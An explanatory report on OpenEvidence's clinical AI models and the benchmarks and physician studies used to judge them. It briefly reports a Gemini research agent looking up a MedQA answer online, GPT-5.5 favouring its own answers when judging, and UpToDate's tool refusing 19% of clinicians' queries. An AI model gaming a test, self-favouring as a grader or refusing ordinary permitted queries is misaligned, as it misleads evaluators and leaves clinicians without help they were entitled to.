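Systems of every kind omitted necessary advice. Lazarus reports that omissions made up 76.6% of all harmful errors, and Wu and colleagues put the share above 80% for severe errors. The strict grader probably inflates these figures somewhat, but a separate benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), found a similar pattern. On a scale where the worst answers get 3, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm from bad advice and 1.13 for harm from missing advice. Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch, because an answer that lacks an important test can look just as polished as a complete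 one. Citations don't help, because they don't show what is missing. If Darwin's high score holds up on the private cases, fewer dangerous omissions would be its most useful improvement.

Other companies have since advertised scores on the same tests. In November 2026 Medscape, a medical news and education company, announced strong results on HealthBench Professional and on a second version of NOHARM. Scores on that version may not be comparable with Darwin's.

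### How these leads compare with the one on MedQA

On MedQA, Darwin beat Claude Fable 5 by two questions, the largest margin possible because Fable 5 missed only two. On MedXpertQA, Darwin missed about 666 questions, 22% fewer than the next-best model, which missed about 855. That gap is too large to be explained by luck, and OpenEvidence could not have chosen which questions counted because it used the whole MedXpertQA text set.

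Darwin leads by more points on HealthBench Professional and NOHARM than on MedXpertQA, and their tasks are closer to what doctors ask. But those leads depend more on decisions that OpenEvidence made or has not fully explained, including the prompts, the treatment of long answers and the use of public cases. The MedXpertQA result is therefore the strongest evidence that Darwin is better than the general-purpose models, though only at choosing the right option in an exam.

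## What outside tests found about OpenEvidence

As of early December 2026, outside researchers appear to have tested only OpenEvidence products that predate the four models launched in September. The older results are still relevant to the launch because they include an independently measured MedQA score, and the company's reaction to that score in June is hard to reconcile with its September announcement.

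### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of five AI systems by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and the University of Texas at Austin. Two were clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (the AI version of the UpToDate reference work). The others were the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the team used 500 MedQA questions, 100 real queries from clinicians, and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations marked against rubrics.

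The makers of general-purpose models offer an API, which lets a program send hundreds of questions. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that clinical AI companies typically do not give researchers one. The team therefore typed every question into OpenEvidence and UpToDate by hand.

The scores for the real queries come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies:

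| System | MedQA | 95% interval | HealthBench (of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 95.6% to 98.5% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 91.8% to 95.9% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 87.3% to 92.5% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 86.6% to 92.0% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 85.3% to 90.9% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | | not tested | 3.27 |

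The team calculated the intervals for the two clinical tools, and the same formula gives the intervals for the other three. The team added Google AI Overview, the AI summary at the top of Google search results, to the last test because clinicians see it often. It did about as well as the tools built for clinicians.

On MedQA, OpenEvidence got 448 questions right, 39 fewer than Gemini, 23 fewer than GPT-5.2 and three fewer than Claude. The difference between OpenEvidence and Claude could easily be luck.

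### The earlier version with older models

The team had posted a first version in December 2025. In it, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared the same two clinical tools with an earlier generation of general-purpose models:

| System | MedQA (95% interval) | HealthBench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
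| GPT-5 | 96.2% (94.1 to 97.6) | 97.0% (96.0 to 98.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% (92.3 to 96.3) | 90.5% (88.7 to 92.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% (88.6 to 93.6) | 87.7% (85.5 to 89.9) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% (86.6 to 92.0) | 74.3% (71.4 to 77.2) |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% (85.3 to 90.9) | 75.2% (72.3 to 78.1) |

The clinical tools have identical MedQA scores in both versions because the team did not repeat that test on them. OpenEvidence's answers date from September 2025, while the general-purpose models in the published study answered in February 2026. The five-month gap is unfair to a product that changes often, but it does not explain the result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to OpenEvidence in age, and both beat it by more than chance would explain, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

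The HealthBench scores reveal more about the test than about the tools. OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3 to 62.6 between the two versions, apparently with the same answers, after the team replaced its single model grader, GPT-4.1, with a majority vote of three models. The change of grader alone seems to explain the drop. The other systems lost points too, so OpenEvidence's distance from the top hardly changed.

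Vishwanath and colleagues could only guess why the clinical tools did worse, because the companies keep their designs private. They thought retrieval might be one cause, since poor retrieval can make a model do worse than it would with no retrieval at all.

### How physicians rated the 100 real queries

The 100 queries are the strongest part of the study. Clinicians at NYU Langone typed them into the hospital's private version of GPT during ordinary work, so no company could have trained on them. Twelve US physicians rated the responses, with three physicians per response, without knowing which system had written them. They scored each one from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged anything harmful or invented.

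All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other. A physician's rating of any one answer is therefore poor evidence, and the averages over 100 queries are much better.

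The physicians did not flag any system significantly more often than the others for harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, where its 2.84 was the lowest of the six systems. The team concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

The physicians' written comments only partly support that. When a reviewer asked what kinds of mistakes the systems had made, the team sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers into categories. Some comments went into more than one:

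| Complaint | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4 | 7 |
| Incomplete clinical content | 15 | 17 |
| Left out safety-critical information | 12 | 10 |
| Disorganised or hard to follow | 13 | 4 |

OpenEvidence made about as many factual errors as a typical rival, which fits the team's reading. But it drew more complaints about safety-critical omissions than the three general-purpose models combined, which doesn't fit, because a missing warning is more than a problem of style. These counts are only a rough guide, since comments were optional and several could be about the same answer.

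UpToDate Expert AI had a different problem. It refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%.

### Which objections hold

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and, Spichak reports, wrote to the journal to demand a retraction and an apology. In an email to Spichak, Nadler accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty". UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous standard for a correct answer. The journal's reviewers had raised many of the same problems before publication.

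OpenEvidence said that general-purpose models had seen common benchmark questions with their answers, a problem called contamination. One reviewer had made the same point and asked for questions that no model could have seen. The objection holds for MedQA and HealthBench, which are both public.

The general-purpose models had web search switched on, which made the problem worse because they could have looked up a MedQA question along with its answer, as Wang and colleagues later saw a Gemini research agent do. The reviewers did not discuss this. Gemini's 97.4% is also about the highest score even a perfect doctor could expect. Still, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than the older versions in the preprint, so there is no sign that search helped them much.

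Contamination can raise the rivals' scores without lowering OpenEvidence's. Allowing for faulty questions, an excellent doctor might get 470 to 485 of the 500 right. OpenEvidence got 448, so it probably made at least 20 real mistakes.

The objection does not apply to the 100 private queries. Kucharski quotes the company's complaint that the team added these only after reviewers had criticised the other two tests. That is true, but the reviewers had asked for private questions and blinded physicians, and the team supplied both. One reviewer then wrote that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement. The team agreed and said so in the paper.

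HealthBench comes from OpenAI, and in the first version one OpenAI model marked the answers and another won, which a reviewer called circular. The replacement panel was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models competing against the clinical tools. A majority vote stops any one of them from favouring itself, but all three may give higher marks to a similar style. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that model graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

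OpenEvidence said it lost 20% of the marks in one example for leaving out a particular email header. One example can't show how common this is. But changing graders moved the company's score by 12 points, so the exact HealthBench numbers deserve little trust.

The researchers queried the general-purpose models through their APIs and the clinical tools through a browser, which can cut off or reformat text. The reviewer suggested making the answers similar in length and layout. The researchers refused because clinicians see each product's own layout and might reasonably judge a wordy answer to be worse.

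That defence works only if the raters saw what a user of the website would see. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence a few months later through its API, to avoid the formatting and truncation errors that copying from the web page can cause. Such errors could explain some of the complaints about clarity, and perhaps some of the missing content, but it is unclear how often they occurred in the NYU study.

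None of the three tests allowed follow-up questions. A clinician who finds an answer incomplete can ask for more, so every system probably performs better in use than it did in these tests. But this limit applied to all of them, and general-purpose chatbots are good at follow-ups too, so it is a weak explanation for OpenEvidence's lower scores.

Two clinical tools are not enough to judge clinical AI as a whole. The team dropped its statistical comparison of the clinical tools with the general-purpose models, in which the difference on MedQA had not been significant (p = 0.056), and limited its conclusion to "particular tasks". The published title still contrasts general-purpose models with specialised clinical tools in general, which claims more than the data can support. This objection does not affect OpenEvidence's own scores.

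OpenEvidence claimed that the NYU researchers had asked to use its API for their own medical AI, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stands by the results and disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require. The preprint's disclosure lists several of Oermann's company ties, including consulting for Google, whose model came first in two of the three tests. It does not mention a product at NYU.

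Even if the company's account is right, the physicians did not know whose answers they were rating. A team with a stake in the result could have had more influence by choosing the 100 queries. The scoring guide and some sample queries are public, but the full set of queries is not, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or check the selection. UpToDate's complaint on this point is fair.

The team also did not assess the quality of the citations. OpenEvidence's main selling point is that a doctor can check its sources, so the study left out what may be the product's greatest strength. The team acknowledged this limitation after a reviewer raised it.

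Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman, two outside experts who spoke to Spichak, found the real queries the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi cautioned that general-purpose models write more fluently, which can earn them better ratings from doctors.

### The study that found the opposite

According to Palmer, three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues posted results showing that OpenEvidence had won.

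The test used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers in the same format and said which was better on five criteria. The main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. A system that wins 45%, loses 20% and ties the rest scores +25.

| System | Accuracy (95% interval) | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
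|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence kept its lead in accuracy in several checks. The lead was +17.2 when its answer was shorter, and +22.6 among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, compared with +33.8 among those who had one. If only answers rated "much better" count as wins, the lead shrinks to +9.6, so many of the preferences were mild.

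OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company, and they set their analysis plan in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These safeguards protect the analysis from bias, but not the choice of questions or raters. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account were more likely to finish it (1.6%) than those without (1.0%).

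The accuracy scores measure which answer looked more accurate to a specialist. The median physician spent 127 seconds on a comparison, reading two answers and giving five ratings. That is enough time for a specialist to notice a familiar mistake, but not to check the sources.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, it did much better than OpenEvidence on real queries. In the second, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than Gemini in 40.6% of head-to-head comparisons, and Gemini did worse overall. OpenEvidence changed between February and June, but the two teams also tested different things.

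Each team took its questions from users of one of the competing products. The NYU queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and Feng and colleagues' queries came from clinicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. People learn which questions a tool answers well and bring it those. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, but takes a tricky case to a general-purpose model. Both studies may therefore have used questions that suited the winner.

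The two sets of questions probably differ more in kind than in length, although Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the other study's were far longer. The 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues printed are nearly all single sentences, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Most can be answered from the literature, which is what OpenEvidence built its tool to do. Feng and colleagues also excluded requests for translation, summaries and paperwork. The NYU scoring guide allowed for requests for patient-friendly language, so the NYU set may have included some writing tasks, at which general-purpose models are strong.

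Results also depend on how answers are graded. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again came first, with +14.1 for accuracy (3.3 to 25.3). In the NYU study, AI models grading with HealthBench's rubrics had put it more than 14 points behind every general-purpose model. Newer model versions could explain part of the difference, but the reversal gives some support to OpenEvidence's complaint about the rubrics.

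The study by Feng and colleagues gives less support to the idea that AI graders are biased against specialised tools. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but the model judges generally ranked OpenEvidence best, as the physicians did. The rankings differed mainly in the order of the rest.

Neither study settles which kind of system is better. The NYU team had no commercial stake in OpenEvidence's success, but it chose questions from GPT users and may have scored damaged copies of OpenEvidence's answers. Feng and colleagues had better-matched raters and cleaner copies of the answers, but they depended on the company for nearly everything the raters saw. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors on NOHARM, which neither OpenEvidence nor a maker of general-purpose models designed. This is some evidence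 in favour of specialised systems.

A fairer test would mix questions from users of both kinds of product, collect every answer through an API, and have specialists check the answers against sources. An outside body would have to pay for it and choose the raters.

### From rejecting MedQA to advertising it

In June OpenEvidence dismissed MedQA as contaminated. In late July Nadler told Palmer that it would mislead physicians to compare a model trained on the test answers with one that was not, and said "we kind of reject the premise of the entire thing". He said OpenEvidence would give researchers access to its API case by case, but ruled out multiple-choice benchmarks. He did not see benchmarks "really playing a role among doctors".

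Five weeks later the company launched Darwin with a perfect score on a multiple-choice benchmark, and it was MedQA.

OpenEvidence did caution that benchmarks test a model working alone. In the same blog post, which TechTarget quotes, it proposed judging an answer by whether it helps a physician make a better decision, a standard it credited to Feng and colleagues. This is a sensible warning about all four of Darwin's scores, but it does not address contamination, the company's main objection in June. OpenEvidence does not appear to have explained why it cited a test in its favour in September after dismissing unfavourable results from that test as contaminated in June.

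Nadler said that OpenEvidence had made an "active choice" not to train on test questions. If that was also true of Darwin, the two positions can be reconciled, because contamination could only have helped Darwin's rivals, and beating them would be more impressive. But OpenEvidence would have to show that Darwin had not seen the questions. Its physicians screened out faulty questions, but that does not remove memorised ones.

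The NYU team's 89.6% is from a product that OpenEvidence has since replaced. Because the company doesn't allow multiple-choice tests through its API, researchers who wanted to give Osler the same 500 questions would probably have to type them in by hand again.

### Deciding how urgently a patient needs care

A smaller study tested OpenEvidence on triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reused a test that other researchers had given to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public.

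The test has 30 clinical scenarios. Clinicians wrote two versions of each, one with only the patient's symptoms and one that added objective clinical data. Each of these 60 vignettes appeared in 16 variants, for a total of 960 prompts. The variants changed details such as the patient's demographic group or whether the text included an "anchoring" statement, a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency. In half of the prompts the right level of care was clear, and the other half were borderline.

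OpenEvidence recommended a level of care in 449 of the 480 clear cases, and 71.3% of those recommendations were correct. Counting the 31 refusals as failures would lower this to about 67%. Its errors were mostly on the cautious side:

| Error | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Rated an emergency as less urgent | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Sent a patient who could stay at home to more urgent care | 68.0% | 64.8% |

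The two products were about equally likely to overstate the urgency of minor problems, but ChatGPT Health missed four times as many emergencies. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*, the cases it misjudged included impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health would have told such patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

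The comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest, because all the clear emergencies may have come from only two scenarios. Each scenario produces 32 prompts, and both emergency figures are consistent with a total of 64, of which ChatGPT Health missed 33 and OpenEvidence 8. Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who made a similar complaint about the original test, saying that ChatGPT Health's misses came from two scenarios, and about 85% of them from just one. A product that handles that one scenario well will look far safer, even if it would do no better on other emergencies.

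OpenAI also objected that the test had made ChatGPT Health choose a level of care from a list without asking questions. When its staff reran the test and let the model answer freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. Researchers at Macquarie University concluded that the rate of missed emergencies depends heavily on the format. OpenEvidence's results come from the same set of prompts, so the same doubt applies to its 12.5% figure. Jia and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for ChatGPT Health rather than testing the two products side by side.

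The study's internal comparisons are more reliable because they change one detail at a time in the same cases. They also test whether an answer stays the same after a change that should not matter, which a single MedQA score cannot show. Anchoring statements had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence's recommendations (odds ratio 1.08, where 1 means no effect), while ChatGPT Health had been susceptible to them. But the interval of 0.62 to 1.88 is wide, so a moderate effect is still possible.

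OpenEvidence judged urgency much better when the prompts included objective data, meaning examination findings and test results. With symptoms alone, it underrated 25% of the emergencies. With the data it underrated none, and the rate at which it overrated minor problems fell from 78.7% to 57.8%. It refused to answer 65 of the 960 prompts; all 65 gave only symptoms, and none described an emergency. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence how urgent a patient's case is should therefore include the examination findings and test results.

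## Whether OpenEvidence improves physicians' decisions

When OpenEvidence published Darwin's scores, it cautioned that benchmarks test a model working alone, which "does not match the reality of how clinical decision support tools are used today", according to a company blog post quoted by TechTarget. The company proposed judging an answer by whether it helps a physician make a better decision.

To apply that standard, researchers have to compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, and none of Darwin's four scores comes from such a comparison. Kucharski recalls a conversation with Megan Stevenson of the University of Virginia, who worked on algorithms in the justice system. Stevenson said academics in that field had mostly compared humans with machines, but in practice the question is usually whether a human with a machine does better than a human alone.

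### The paper behind the standard

OpenEvidence credits the standard to "Feng et al. (2026)", which is almost certainly the June study in which specialists preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues argue that the usual medical benchmarks are a poor guide to a tool's usefulness in practice because the questions are hypothetical and tidier than real ones, graders often judge topics outside their own field, and rubrics fix in advance what a good answer must contain.

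Feng and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid these problems. They also assessed usefulness separately from accuracy, asking which answer was "more useful for providing high-quality clinical care". For example, an answer about a bladder infection could be entirely correct but of little help if it didn't give a dose.

But the study did not measure decisions. The physicians read answers to other doctors' questions, with no patient to treat, and nobody recorded what they would have done without the answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might rate the same answers differently while caring for a patient, and hope their data will help the field move towards measuring how the answers affect clinical judgement and, eventually, patients.

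Ratings are also an imperfect substitute, as two of their results show. All four systems, even the lowest-ranked, came out ahead on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. A longer answer may contain more correct detail, but it may also just look more thorough. The physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify (0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is worrying because OpenEvidence's main protection against errors is that doctors can check its sources.

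### Studies of doctors using OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence's *Announcements* (2025) includes an April 2025 Mayo Clinic study whose main finding was that the tool "performs comparably to physician CDM [clinical decision-making] in common clinical scenarios". This study also compares the tool with physicians. If the tool usually reaches the same plan as the doctor, it will seldom change what the doctor does.

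*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the tool often reinforced decisions rather than altering them. Reinforcement can give an unsure doctor more confidence to go ahead with a correct plan, but it does harm when the plan is wrong.

In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions and rated the answers. They judged about 88% to be completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower marks for comprehensiveness (73%). Searches from the US matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. The raters were the paper's authors, and they rated the answers without using them to treat patients.

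A randomised trial called PRECISE came closer to testing decisions. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence’s PRECISE Trial*, internal medicine doctors worked through patient cases in an online session of about 90 minutes, half with OpenEvidence and half with GPT-4. Evaluators who did not know which tool each doctor had used scored the reasoning, and the trial also measured speed and confidence. Montefiore Medical Center in New York completed the trial on 30 December 2025 with 27 participants, according to the registry entry, *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

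Even when the trial's results are available, they will settle little. With 13 or 14 doctors in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was larger than one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who outperforms 85% of colleagues. Every participant had an AI tool, so the trial cannot show whether OpenEvidence is better than no AI.

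Cambridge Health Alliance, a health system in Massachusetts, is studying this question in real clinics. Veeva's *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists the main aim as determining whether trainee doctors who use OpenEvidence make clinically appropriate decisions. BiotechHunter's listing of the same study gives 20 participants and a planned end date of 30 September 2026. For safety, the trainees must also consult a standard reference such as PubMed or UpToDate. This precaution is sensible, but it will make it hard to tell which source led to a good decision. The study also has no group working without OpenEvidence.

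In a randomised trial of a similar product, Arkangel AI, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026, *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*) found that physicians who searched with the tool gave more valid answers to medical questions in about the same time.

Trials of general-purpose models have had mixed results. In one, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on plans for managing patients than doctors without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In another, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

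### The randomised experiment in the NOHARM study

The best evidence comes from the physician part of NOHARM, the benchmark that measures potential harm from medical advice. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified US generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of these conditions:

| Condition | What the physician could use | Plans written |
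|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Internet search and reference works, but no AI | 202 |
| AI-assisted | A chat window with GPT-5.4 | 202 |
| Any resource | Anything, including OpenEvidence | 202 |

Every physician worked under all three conditions, so a difference between the conditions cannot be due to one group having better doctors. Wu and colleagues also varied the order of the conditions, in case physicians improved with practice or grew tired.

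Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the conventional one, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap was wider when plans were compared by whether the physician used AI, regardless of assigned condition. That comparison is weaker evidence, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill from those who didn't, or may have used it for different cases.

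The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored lower than the leading models alone. Part of the reason is that many physicians hardly used the AI. Only 72 of the 101 sent GPT-5.4 any messages. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a higher score.

The transcripts also contain many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have been better than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, so each could have corrected some of the other's.

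The scores may exaggerate how much worse the physicians' judgement was. NOHARM's grader is strict about omissions, many of which concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor may tell every patient when to come back but not think to write it down. For the same reason, some of the gain from AI could reflect more complete written answers rather than better decisions.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can help generalists write better plans for difficult outpatient cases. It is weaker evidence about OpenEvidence, because physicians received GPT-5.4 in the AI-assisted condition. In the any-resource condition, they chose their own tools, and only some of those tools were associated with higher scores.

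### What it means that physicians chose OpenEvidence

In July 2026 OpenEvidence issued a press release about the any-resource condition. Its headline was that physicians had chosen OpenEvidence over every other AI chatbot combined. OpenEvidence accounted for 22.3% of responses, while ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other external AI together accounted for 19.8%.

Those percentages correspond to 45 and 40 of the 202 responses. If no response used both, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. Each physician wrote two of the responses, so three physicians with different habits could have reversed the order.

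The headline omits the word "external", which seems to exclude the study's own GPT-5.4 chat window. Wu and colleagues counted 222 cases in which a physician sent that chat at least one message, but the AI-assisted condition had only 202 cases. At least 20 must have come from another condition, most likely the one where physicians could use anything. Adding them to the 40 could put general-purpose chatbots ahead of OpenEvidence.

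Even a large lead would show only what physicians prefer. They may choose OpenEvidence because it is free, quick to use and already on their phones, but these advantages don't necessarily improve their decisions.

The company argues that frequent use is better evidence than a benchmark, because doctors quickly recognise a bad tool and stop using it. This argument has some merit, since a tool that often gave obviously wrong answers would probably lose users. According to the French-language summary of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) study of OpenEvidence queries, 90% of users return from one month to the next.

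But many mistakes aren't obvious, especially omissions. If a patient gets worse months later, perhaps under another doctor's care, nobody may connect this with the answer. In the JAMA study, between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were outside the doctor's own field, where mistakes are harder to recognise.

Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 29 physicians and medical students tried a similar assistant for five days, but nobody checked whether its answers were accurate. The 16 who completed the final survey gave the assistant a net promoter score of 81.2, on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures willingness to recommend a product.

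### How a better model can leave decisions almost unchanged

A much more accurate model than OpenEvidence's current one would improve doctors' decisions only if doctors asked it the right question, recognised when it was right and acted on its advice.

The NOHARM transcripts show that doctors sometimes ignore a right answer, but not every omission is a mistake. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". NOHARM rates only medical harm, not cost, so a plan can lose marks for leaving out a step that a doctor had sensible reasons to skip.

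They can also accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. A more accurate model can make this worse, because a physician who has seen a hundred good answers may not look closely at the next one.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or from a human specialist. That is reasonable if the two are equally reliable, but it also means that labelling advice as AI-generated may do little to make doctors more careful.

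Finally, doctors can **ask an incomplete question**. They have to decide which facts to type, while a benchmark question already contains the facts its writer thought relevant. In the triage test by Jia and colleagues, OpenEvidence underrated emergencies only when the prompt left out examination findings and test results. Connecting the tool to patients' records should help if the missing fact is in the record.

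An invented example shows how these problems combine. A doctor working alone gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right. On the same cases, the old model gets 900 right and the new model gets 960. When doctor and model disagree, the doctor switches to the model's answer one time in five, whether or not the model is right. If both are wrong, the decision stays wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
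| Right answers by the model alone | 900 | 960 |
| Cases where only the model is right | 140 | 170 |
| Cases where only the doctor is right | 40 | 10 |
| Doctor's mistakes corrected | 28 | 34 |
| Doctor's right decisions spoiled | 8 | 2 |
| Right decisions by the doctor with the model | 820 | 832 |

The new model is six percentage points more accurate, but the doctor improves by only 1.2 points.

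Now suppose that 30 of the doctor's mistakes come from overlooking a symptom. The benchmark includes the symptom, and the new model correctly answers those 30 cases, which the old model got wrong. In the clinic, the doctor doesn't enter the symptom, so the new model also gets those cases wrong. It then corrects 28 mistakes instead of 34, and the total falls to 826, so a six-point gain on the benchmark becomes a 0.6-point gain in the clinic.

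The doctor's habits matter more here than the upgrade. A doctor who switched two times in five would make 840 right decisions even with the old model. A doctor who could always tell whether they or the model was right would make 940, more than the old model gets right alone. Wu and colleagues found that physicians were missing this kind of gain.

The example also shows that a doctor's review can lower accuracy, because the old model alone gets 900 cases right and the doctor using it gets 820. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of a JAMA article, raises this possibility for real clinics because clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. This doesn't justify removing the doctor from hospital care, since the example assumes that someone has already examined the patient and written down everything that matters, which is a large part of a doctor's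 work.

### What is known about patients

No published study appears to have measured whether patients do better when their doctors use OpenEvidence. The JAMA study covered 950,000 clinicians but measured only who used the tool and what they asked. Anupam Jena, its corresponding author and one of Feng's co-authors, told Harvard Medical School that information on how AI is affecting patients is still limited.

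MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not yet enough evidence that any of these systems makes patients healthier. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the NOHARM study, thinks that standard is too high for what is essentially a reference work, since nobody expects one to affect outcomes by itself. His defence is fair for a tool used to look up drug doses, but it is harder to apply to Snow or Darwin, which OpenEvidence built to help with diagnosis and treatment in complicated cases.

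*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a randomised trial of an AI model, is meant to measure outcomes directly. The trial had not started recruiting by May 2026, and it is unclear whether it will involve OpenEvidence.

Such trials have to be large, because most patients would get the same treatment with or without the tool. Suppose 15% of patients normally return to hospital within a month of going home, and OpenEvidence lowered this to 14%. A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole clinics. Few academic teams could manage that alone, but OpenEvidence says it works with more than 500 health systems. A hospital group about to connect the tool to its patient records could switch it on first in randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients with patients at the clinics still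 waiting.

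## Why Darwin is available only by application

A hospital group could already run such a trial with Osler, Sackett or Snow. To run one with Darwin, it would first have to persuade OpenEvidence to give it access.

### Who can use Darwin

OpenEvidence calls Darwin a research preview and offers it to institutional partners, research collaborators, and accredited AI researchers at academic institutions. According to TechTarget, they can use the model only for specific applications. Van Weelie describes the academics as benchmarking the safety of clinical AI. A medical licence is enough to use the other three models but not Darwin.

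News reports name only one partner, the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US patient organisation that has worked with OpenEvidence since March 2026. According to NORD's *National Organization for Rare Disorders and OpenEvidence Partner* (2026), the two are building a library of rare-disease summaries for doctors and patients, with AI summarising the literature and specialists reviewing the result. Rare diseases suit a model built for hard cases, since a doctor may see a particular one only once in a career.

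OpenEvidence does not appear to have published its criteria for granting access to Darwin, explained what makes a researcher "accredited", or said whether users may publish unfavourable results. OpenAI has been more open about GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserves access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research, and maintain strong security and governance controls. These criteria are broad, but applicants can use them to prepare.

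### The dual-use argument

OpenEvidence restricts Darwin on the grounds that medical ability is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. The company argues, according to van Weelie, that a model that reasons at the frontier of virology, immunology and human genetics could speed up research relevant to bioweapons and help people edit the human germline outside mainstream oversight. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

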